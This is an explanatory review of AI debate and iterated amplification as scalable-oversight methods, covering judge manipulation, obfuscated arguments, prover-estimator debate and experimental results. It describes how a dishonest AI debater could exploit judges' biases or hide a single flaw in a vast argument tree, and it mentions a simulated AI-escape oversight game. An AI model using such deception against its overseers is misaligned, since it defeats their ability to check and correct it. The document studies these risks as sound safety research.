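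Another commenter suggested deducting points from debaters whenever they ask to examine a claim more closely, and having the judge ignore claims that the debaters still dispute. An honest debater with a finite argument would lose points only until it reached a claim the judge could verify, while a debater with a circular argument would never reach one and would keep losing points.

### Pressure on the judge

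The strongest counterargument for amplification is that imitation does less to encourage models to exploit human weaknesses. Debate rewards a model for changing the judge's mind, whether it does so by explaining the truth or by exploiting a bias. In imitative amplification, the model only learns to match the team's answer, so training does not reward a subanswer for being persuasive.

A debater who is losing also has a reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues compared this to Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight because losing by many points is no worse than losing by a few. In debate, the equivalent gamble might be a misleading argument that usually fails. They suggested having the judge score debates on a scale from −1 to 1, so that a debater who made a bad position worse would get a lower score. A copy in imitative amplification isn't competing, so it has no reason to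 gamble.

In the worst case, a powerful model might find words that make a person do something dangerous. Irving and colleagues thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this, so they proposed keeping statements short. An attack would then take several turns, and Bob could win by pointing it out.

Wei Dai noted that this requires Bob to know about the same human weakness, recognise the attack and convince the judge in time. The paper also suggested that developers might notice an attack if one side started winning every debate. Wei Dai replied that a model might attack only when it could disguise it. For example, a judge vulnerable to conspiracy theories might be at risk only in debates about history or current events.

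Short statements also have a drawback, which Wei Dai illustrated with a debate over which of two programs is better. If the debaters have no room to explain a good overall design, they may favour small, fast programs because size and speed are easier to argue for. Irving agreed that debate would be biased towards answers that short debates can settle, but said this could also be seen as a bias towards answers that people can be confident in.

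Christiano co-wrote the paper but was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack". He thought short statements would help but would not solve the problem.

Developers also have to decide how much debaters should know about the judge. In an informal debate about quantum computing, Irving argued the honest side, and the judge misunderstood how he had framed the question. The judge said little, so nobody corrected the misunderstanding, and Irving's case became harder to make. More information about the judge would help an honest debater explain things, but would also help a dishonest one find the judge's weaknesses. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving said that if debate is safe only when developers hide information from the debaters, perhaps they should not use it.

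All this supports the view that imitation puts less pressure on judges. But Irving replied that neither he nor Christiano would rely heavily on supervised learning for safety, which weakens the argument. Christiano expected to use reinforcement learning as well in the long run, which would again reward the model for answers that people approve of. The copies would still have no side to defend, so some of the difference from debate would remain.

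Pure imitation can also leave mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a model's subanswers mislead the person into giving the same answer that the model would have given alone. The model then matches the team perfectly, so training has nothing to correct. The 100 + 100 example is a harmless version of this, because a model that always says 150 will agree with a team that relies on it. Debate might reward a model for finding such a state. Imitation does not, but it would not move the model out of one either.

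## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate exposes a lie only if the honest debater can show where the argument fails. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build arguments that both sides know are wrong, although neither can identify the faulty step. They called these obfuscated arguments.

### Physics debates between people

Researchers found the problem during the OpenAI project that had produced the cross-examination rule. Two people debated a physics question before a judge who knew little physics, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. The questions involved things like icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In each round the debaters stated claims and objections, and the debate then moved on to one disputed claim. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

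The first judges, recruited online, did badly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and missed at least one easy physics question. The second condition ensured the debate problems were still hard for them.

New rules dealt with the evasive answers and shifting definitions that dishonest debaters relied on at first, but the researchers found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a debater could build one for every physics question they were studying. In their published examples, they saw no way to find the flaw except by checking every node of the tree, and at the early splits they could not tell which half contained it.

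Arguments for the correct answers looked much the same. Two of them had around 30 nodes each, with less than half of the tree written out, and an error in any one of many nodes could have invalidated the whole argument. The debaters also disagreed very little about the leaves, by about 100% against 96% at most, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater.

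This evidence consists of examples, not win rates. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Irving and others had already pointed out that good play can require an impossible amount of computation. The new finding was that people could create such situations in ordinary language, apparently on any topic they tried.

### Splitting a false claim into plausible parts

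To build an obfuscated argument for a false claim $F$, the dishonest debater picks some statement $A$ that has about a 50% chance of being true and argues:

1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If $A$ is false, it is the first, because logicians count "if $A$ then $F$" as true whenever $A$ is false. If $A$ is true, it is the second, because $F$ is false. The honest debater knows that $F$ is false, but this doesn't help them choose between the two.

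The dishonest debater can then defend each part in the same way, using new statements $B$ and $C$ that are also about 50% likely. This gives four parts.

| Part of the argument | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If $B$, then $A$ | $A$ is false and $B$ is true |
| If "if $B$, then $A$" holds, then $A$ | $A$ and $B$ are both false |
| If $C$, then "if $A$, then $F$" | $A$ and $C$ are both true |
| If the statement in the row above holds, then "if $A$, then $F$" | $A$ is true and $C$ is false |

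There is still only one false part, and each part is equally likely to be false. After 20 such rounds, one part out of 1,048,576 is false.

In the physics debates, $A$ would be a relevant-sounding claim that an honest debater might also make. After enough rounds, the dishonest debater has either reached a claim that happens to be true or collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

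A debater can be sure that an argument contains an error without being able to find it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A primality test can prove that it has smaller prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking some number $X$ and claiming that there are no such factors below $X$ and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is wrong, but reliably knowing which would amount to being able to factor the number.

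They didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that checking a primality test is much easier than factoring. With the physics arguments, the honest debater had no such explanation to give. An expert may find an argument suspicious because similar approaches have failed on other problems, but cannot easily turn that experience into reasons a judge can check.

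### One chance in a million

Suppose a liar splits a claim into ten parts, then splits each of those into ten, and so on for six levels. The tree has $10^6$ leaves, and one is false. A challenger who can only pick at random has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the right part at each level, so the chance of following the flaw to the bottom is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

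It would take about 3 million debates to have a 95% chance of reaching the flaw at least once, so training on these debates would reward the dishonest debater almost every time.

Random mistakes by the judge make this worse. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, a million debates about this argument produce about 10,000 mistaken rejections and about one correct one. A true argument of the same size also produces about 10,000 rejections, so the liar's record looks the same as an honest debater's.

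The judge also cannot reject a large argument just because an opponent says it is flawed. A dishonest debater can claim that a correct argument contains an error nobody can find, so true claims that need long arguments would lose. But if the judge accepts large arguments whenever nobody can find a flaw, dishonest debaters can use flawed ones to defend false claims.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish a claim only if the argument for it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it fail. For debaters with realistic computing power, they compared this to the complexity class MA, which is like NP except that the checker can use random numbers and may occasionally be wrong. Researchers had earlier hoped that debate could reach PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination.

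A reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument at the start. This approach, which works in much the same way as doubly-efficient debate, prevents obfuscation but limits debate to arguments short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short even when a version people can judge would be far too long for the system to produce.

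### Does amplification escape?

In ordinary amplification, a careful person chooses how to split the question into subquestions, and nobody has a reason to plant a flaw. But the same kind of flaw can appear by accident if the person asks subquestions that the model cannot answer.

Suppose someone who doesn't know any primality tests asks whether RSA-2048 is prime. They divide the numbers from 2 up to its square root into a million ranges and ask whether each contains a factor. Exactly one does, but a model that cannot factor the number will do best by always answering "no", which is right for the other 999,999. From these answers, the person concludes that the number is prime. No single answer looks wrong, and spot checks would almost certainly miss the one wrong answer.

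Somebody who knew a primality test would instead split the question into the steps of the test, which the model can carry out. So whoever splits a question has to be careful and also know which subquestions the model can answer reliably.

The risk grows when a trained model chooses the splits. Suppose 1% of the possible ways to support a false answer have no flaw that a person would notice. If a model tries 500 of them and training rewards whatever the person approves, the chance that it finds at least one the person can't fault is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the reward selects splits with well-hidden flaws. A questioner that only imitates people is under much less pressure to find such splits.

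Barnes and Christiano call the problem a possible "important quantitative limitation for both IDA and Debate" (IDA is another name for iterated amplification). They mention HCH only in a footnote, which says the factored cognition hypothesis is roughly equivalent to the claim that a large HCH tree could compute the answer. They do not say that obfuscated arguments would fool HCH itself. HCH works through the whole tree, so it should reach the false leaf if people can check every leaf. The difficulty comes from trying to avoid that work, which debate does by following one path and amplification by distillation.

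They say little more about amplification. When a reader asked for details, the reply described the equivalent problem as "a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer", and added that we cannot always tell such a tree from one that gives the right answer without unpacking the whole tree. The reply promised a longer post, but a later reader could not find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also lists amplification among the methods with this problem, again without an experiment.

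The argument that amplification shares the problem is still convincing, because it assumes only that the model cannot answer some question and that a person does not realise this. Amplification has no opponent, so nobody may suspect a mistake, whereas the honest side in the physics debates at least knew that the conclusion was false.

### Letting Bob be unsure

Bob may not need to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2025, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true.

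1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into parts, and Bob gives a probability for each. He can also say how the parts are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
3. An agreed rule combines Bob's estimates for the parts. If the result is higher or lower than his estimate for the whole claim, Alice gains if she said in which direction he was off and loses if she named the wrong one.
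4. Alice picks a part whose probability she thinks is wrong, and it becomes the next claim to split.
5. At the bottom, the judge decides whether the last claim is true, and Alice wins or loses according to how far off Bob's estimate was and whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The amounts at stake grow at each level, so Bob loses more from a late mistake than from an early one.

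Take a false claim with ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and suppose that neither player knows which. Bob gives the whole claim a 0% chance of being true and each part 90%. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the part is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying that 90% is too high. If she splits the part into ten more, Bob gives each of those a 99% chance of being correct, and by the sixth level he gives each part 99.9999%. In the original game, Bob had to guess the faulty part each time and nearly always lost. In this version he can admit that he doesn't know where the flaw is, and Alice can't gain from his uncertainty.

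If Alice does know where the flaw is, she can pick that part, say that 90% is too high and gain 0.9. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, Irving replied that the method assumes Alice and Bob are the same model or similar ones, so Bob should know whatever Alice knows, especially if he can see her reasoning. Irving accepted that the guarantee fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model.

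Bob resembles the answerer in amplification because he answers every part of a split instead of attacking one, and he does best by being accurate. The consistency check in step 3 also resembles distillation, because Bob loses points when his direct estimate for a claim differs from what his estimates for its parts imply. The main differences are that Bob gives probabilities and that Alice, who chooses the parts, gains from his mistakes, whereas the questioner in ordinary amplification does not benefit when the answerer is wrong.

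### What the theorem promises

The main theorem has two parts. One concerns honest provers, and the other limits what dishonest provers can earn.

An honest Alice can guarantee herself a positive average score against any Bob, however powerful, as long as she can answer every subquestion she raises and her argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$, giving each part at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being wrong changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity the same way, so $\rho$ is 4 for the claim supported by two thirds of the papers and 10 for an argument with ten parts that must all be true.

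The second part says that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her average score low, and the limit falls as she gives more wrong answers. In symbols, if the tree has $d$ levels, her average is at most

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

where Bob can make $\eta$ smaller by computing more. This holds even if Alice's argument is unstable and neither player can answer the subquestions. Instability can therefore cost an honest Alice the debate, but it does not help her lie.

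Together, these results mean that Alice does best by answering nearly all questions truthfully if stable arguments exist for nearly all of them. This assumes that Bob can adapt to whatever strategy she has settled on, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training.

The first version of the paper contained an error in this theorem. That version defined stability using the probability of each part given the others. The July 2026 version uses each part's overall probability instead. According to that version, three new co-authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error.

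The theorem is less practical than it sounds. An honest Alice is guaranteed only $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With six levels, this is 1 in 16,384 when $\rho$ is 4, and 1 in 10 million when $\rho$ is 10. The paper describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound on his computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ parts, which is about a billion when $q$ is 10. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but it builds his strategy by a method that would require knowing the true answers, so training would have to find him another way.

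### True arguments that cannot afford a mistake

Barnes praised the technical work in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had never doubted that a protocol could stop liars by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she was concerned that it would also reject true arguments. The honest physics arguments from 2020 depended on many steps all being right, and she did not think the new protocol could handle them.

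She hoped that obfuscated arguments might turn out to be rare, or that honest debaters might usually find a stable argument. She thought the honest side in 2020 may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, a better protocol might detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to know where a flaw would be. Similarly, a mathematician can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even though the full proof is long.

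Irving agreed with her. He added that most later debate experiments had been too small or too weak to detect the problem, and that researchers had therefore done too little empirical work on it.

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob can object that an argument is too sensitive to error. This protocol is simpler than prover-estimator debate and handles the same class of stable arguments. Its guarantee holds for every question, while that of prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

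This protocol does not help with fragile arguments either. If an argument has six levels, and each claim splits into ten parts that must all be true, the number of debates needed is again on the order of a million. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box. Their proof covers any checker that sees the whole tree and can ask people a limited number of questions, so it should also apply to someone who audits an amplification tree with spot checks. One possible way round the limit is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, but nobody has yet turned this into a protocol.

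### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with prover-estimator debate. They gave reading-comprehension questions about long passages to two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Stronger commercial models judged the debates in place of a human.

Neither copy learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% over about 100 rounds of training, and the prover hardly changed from the model it started as. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator rated nearly everything close to 50%.

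Guan and Hou describe these failures as structural and not a result of small scale. This is hard to accept because the limitations they list include small models, shallow trees and unreliable verdicts from the judge. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge's verdicts, which is closer to supervised learning than to the game in the theorem. They included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. The experiment is evidence that incentives that are good in theory may not be enough to get training started.

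### An unsolved requirement of the safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that debate needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, along with debate training itself, a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviour, and good human input. If all four are in place, it argues, training will reward the behaviour that developers want. Without a solution to obfuscated arguments, a research agent could become very good at debate by learning to hide errors where no opponent can locate them, so its success would not be evidence of honesty.

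The sketch appeared in May 2025, a month before prover-estimator debate, and concludes that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques". Prover-estimator debate meets part of the requirement, because in theory a debater gains nothing by obfuscating. But the safety case also needs an honest agent to be able to win, which requires stable arguments for the questions it faces in AI research. Enough independent evidence guarantees that such arguments exist, but Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often there is enough in practice, and whether a human judge could tell that the evidence is independent.

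## What experiments with people and models have shown

Researchers have measured how well people and models split questions into parts, and how much an opponent helps a weaker judge, but mostly separately, on different tasks and with different models.

### Early tests of splitting

The only published test of the full amplification loop covered here is from 2018. Besides the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues trained models to evaluate a chain of definitions, add up a function over all inputs matching a pattern, find the label attached to a group of linked points, and find the shortest route through a network. The models learned all five tasks. Training started with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever the model matched at least 85% of the team's answers.

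In the shortest-route task, the program that stood in for the person did not always split a question into smaller ones. To find the first step from one point to another, it asked the model that same question, then either asked again or picked a random neighbouring point, and kept whichever candidate seemed closer to the destination. This method takes the best of several attempts, as does the split Christiano suggested for breaking a cryptosystem, so success on this task is partly evidence for trial and error, not only for decomposition.

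The program could also look up basic facts, such as whether two points were connected, and the answers it got were always right. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tested recursive decomposition by giving people small parts of a problem and limited time. One goal was for people who had not read a textbook to solve its hardest exercise together. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth read Ought's results as failures. Shah had already given a reason for caution about that reading in his discussion with Harth. He did not expect a small group to solve such exercises without extra tricks, and he did not think Ought expected it either. Ought had discussed early on how to build much larger trees of subproblems, for example by automating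 some of the splitting and reusing earlier work.

Shah also thought Ought had chosen tests whose success would support a safety argument but whose failure would not rule the idea out. This is a fair defence, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. Harth asked whether this meant amplification might work even if no such exercise with people could ever demonstrate it, and Shah agreed.

Amplification also requires less of people than Ought's tests did. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, they still provide a useful training signal. A better test for amplification would therefore measure whether splitting a question once improves the answer at all.

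OpenAI researchers came closer to a realistic task in 2021, when they trained a model with human feedback to summarise books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, until a single summary covered the book. People could check each summary without reading the whole book. But a book already comes in consecutive passages, so this task avoids the hardest part of decomposition, which is working out what to ask.

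### A million steps without a mistake

Splitting a task creates more chances for error. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier experiments, language models writing out the whole solution usually failed with more than five or six disks.

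In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave every move in a Towers of Hanoi puzzle to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, and both went to the next call.

For each move, the system kept collecting answers until one had three more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, then a lead of $k$ votes picks the right answer with probability

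$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of getting every move right without voting is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one move in a billion, which gives the whole run about a 99.9% chance of success. The actual run had no mistakes.

Small pieces matter here because votes have to match exactly. A model that gets 99% of single moves right gets a sequence of 100 moves completely right only about 37% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for reliable voting grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call.

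The errors were not entirely independent. The first two answers for the same move were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The system therefore discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words), because the model's reasoning was more likely to have gone wrong in those cases. This reduced the number of repeated errors.

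The result supports the earlier calculation that voting can protect a very large computation from random errors. It provides little evidence about fixed errors and none about whether a model can find a good way to split a problem, because the prompt supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers from a system that also proposes splits and votes on them.

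### Models that choose their own splits

In some newer systems, the model determines when to split a problem. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a recursive model as one that can pause, hand a subproblem to a fresh copy of itself, and continue with only the answer that copy returns. This structure is close to that of HCH, with a language model in place of each person.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested a version of recursive decomposition designed for very long inputs. The system stores the input in a programming environment. The main model writes code to inspect the input, divide it up and call other models on the pieces, instead of reading it all. At recursion depth 0, the model can only use code. At depth 1, it can call ordinary language models, and at greater depths it can call models that make further calls.

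Two of the tests used a long list of entries. In one, the system had to classify nearly every entry and combine the results. In the other, it had to compare nearly every pair of entries, and it lost points for both missed pairs and wrongly included ones. The table gives scores out of 100. In the GPT-5 runs, the smaller GPT-5 mini handled the calls.

| Model and test | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
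|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, single entries | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Much of GPT-5's improvement on the pairs test came from using code alone, before it could delegate anything. Further recursion added 32 points. The average cost per question was $0.39 at depth 3, compared with $0.16 for the model alone. But the pairs test had only 20 questions and the other test had 50, so small differences mean little.

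Qwen3-Coder did worse on single entries when its calls could make further calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its frequent programming errors, which recursion carried into the calls below. More depth helped GPT-5, which made fewer mistakes at each level.

They also tested how much splitting a problem well helps. On reasoning problems made of interdependent parts, they compared GPT-5.2 alone, GPT-5.2 with recursion, and GPT-5.2 with recursion and hints about how to split them.

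| Subject | Model alone | With recursion | With recursion and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, performance fell considerably when the model chose its own splits, but splitting improved performance when the model had hints. Good ways to split these problems existed, but the model often failed to find them. This is the gap between the weak and strong versions of the factored cognition hypothesis, although here a model did the splitting rather than a person.

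Training may narrow the gap. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 successful examples of a much larger model splitting long tasks. The small model's scores on the four main tests rose by a median of 28.3%, even though the training examples came from other kinds of task.

This resembles the part of amplification that trains a model to imitate how a person splits up a question. Amplification would also train a model to give the final answer directly, whereas the recursive model still makes its calls for every new question. The experiment therefore does not show whether distillation can train a model to match the answers of a large tree of calls without making those calls.

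### Debate between language models

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in the main studies up to 2024, judges were more accurate when they heard two debaters than when they heard one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The benefit was clear when debaters could quote from a story the judge had not read. But in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who worked on several of these studies, notes that Google DeepMind did not get positive results on general-knowledge and science questions with no such text.

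Most of these studies measured whether debate helped the judge. Michael pointed out that the aim is to train more truthful models, which requires a further step. He also thought that the models were not very good at debating or judging, and that making debate competitive might take as much investment as companies already put into reinforcement learning from human feedback. One study trained a Llama model to win debates, and the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved.

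In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in ability between judge and debaters grows. They had pairs of language models debate for three rounds before a model judge, and compared each model's success with its Elo rating, which measures general ability by how often people prefer its answers to those of other models.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, while on a fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability. Engels and colleagues expected debaters not to improve because they argue against each other, so one side's extra skill can cancel the other's. These results are encouraging for debate, but the models were only told to argue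 for a side. They were not trained to find a judge's weaknesses, which should put the most pressure on the judge.

Guan and Hou's 2026 prover-estimator experiment is the most direct attempt to train models on decomposition and opposition together, but the models learned very little.

### Trusting one model to oversee the next

Engels and colleagues also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Iterated amplification is similar in that the model trained in one round helps produce the training data for the next.

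More steps make each gap smaller but create more chances to fail. If the steps are independent and step $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$, the whole sequence succeeds with probability

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, all three succeed only about 51% of the time. That is still better than a single step across the whole gap that would work only 30% of the time.

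Engels and colleagues fitted curves to the results of debate and three other games, then calculated the best number of steps. The other games had models find a hidden opponent in a social deduction game, detect malicious code, and stop a simulated AI system from escaping. For an overall gap of 400 Elo points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven, the calculated chances of success were:

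| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Social deduction | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The fact that debate has the highest figure does not show that it is the best method, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

The researchers did not run any of the nested sequences. Their calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a mistake in one step could make the next overseer untrustworthy. The figures are so far only rough estimates for four simplified games, none of which used amplification.

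### Criticising the critics

Debaters reply to each other partly because criticism may itself be wrong. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a criticism is easier than producing one. They gave 32 people with university degrees five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions each.

Some participants answered the questions themselves. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and chose an answer of their own. At the next level, participants read the two answers and two critiques before choosing. Wen and colleagues compared the results with majority votes that took about the same total effort. They counted one critique of critiques, together with the two answers and two critiques it was based on, as five separate answers.

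| Test | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote at a lower level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at every level, but voting accounts for most of the improvement. The second level of critique beat the best vote by 4 points in mathematics, but by no more than about one question, or about 1.6 points, in other subjects. A third level, tried on two tests, beat the best vote by 3.9 points in English reading and 2.6 points in mathematics.

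The next experiment came closer to having people supervise a stronger system. AI models wrote answers and critiques for harder mathematics and English questions, and people judged them. Working alone, people got 43.8% of the mathematics questions and 34.4% of the English ones right. With answers from the larger of two Qwen models and its critiques of them, they got 70.3% and 64.1% right.

On the English questions, however, the larger model scored 68.0% when it judged the critiques itself, about four points more than people did. Adding the models' critiques of those critiques reduced human accuracy in three of the four combinations of subject and model. Wen and colleagues did not compare these results with votes that took equal effort.

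When models critiqued their own answers with no people involved, the critiques helped very little. Results for Qwen2.5 14B suggest why:

| Answers shown to the model | Correct after critique | Correct after critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% |

The model nearly always accepted two wrong answers. When only one was right, it did little better than choosing at random. Another level of criticism adds little if the critics at every level have the same weakness, just as a second debater doesn't help if he makes the same mistake as the first.

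Wen and colleagues consider their method closer to debate than to decomposition, because it follows one line of criticism instead of answering every subquestion. But their critics don't compete, and the final judge may reject both sides. The experiment therefore tests how useful criticism is, but not the incentives that debate relies on to produce it.

### No direct comparison

No published experiment appears to train or test debate and amplification on the same tasks with the same judge. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) explains that earlier experiments mostly compared debate with a single adviser, and it lists iterated amplification as another proposed method.

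The existing experiments each include only some of the parts that a direct comparison would need.

| Experiment | Splits tasks into parts | Has opponents | Trains on results | Uses human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | In some tests | No |
| Engels and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
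| Wen and colleagues | No | No | No | In some tests |
| Guan and Hou | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The scores cannot be compared across rows. For example, GPT-5's 76 points for comparing pairs and the 51.7% calculated for nested debate measure different things, on tasks of different difficulty. Recursion and debate also help in different ways, because recursion gives a model more computation and debate gives a judge more information about a question that the debaters may already be able to answer.

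Because hints helped GPT-5.2 so much, how well a problem is split probably matters a great deal for both procedures. In debate, the debaters have to find the split. GPT-5.2 often could not find a good one in mathematics and computer science, and a debater with the same weakness would have trouble giving the judge an argument that was easy to check. We can't tell from these results whether people would have found better splits.

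The critique results are evidence against assuming that more rounds of checking will make up for weak checkers. They are weaker evidence against a debater who has learned to find errors, because nobody trained these critics to win. Similarly, the success on Towers of Hanoi makes a large tree of subtasks more plausible when the steps are known and errors vary, but it doesn't show how amplification would perform after several rounds of training on people's imperfect splits of ordinary questions.
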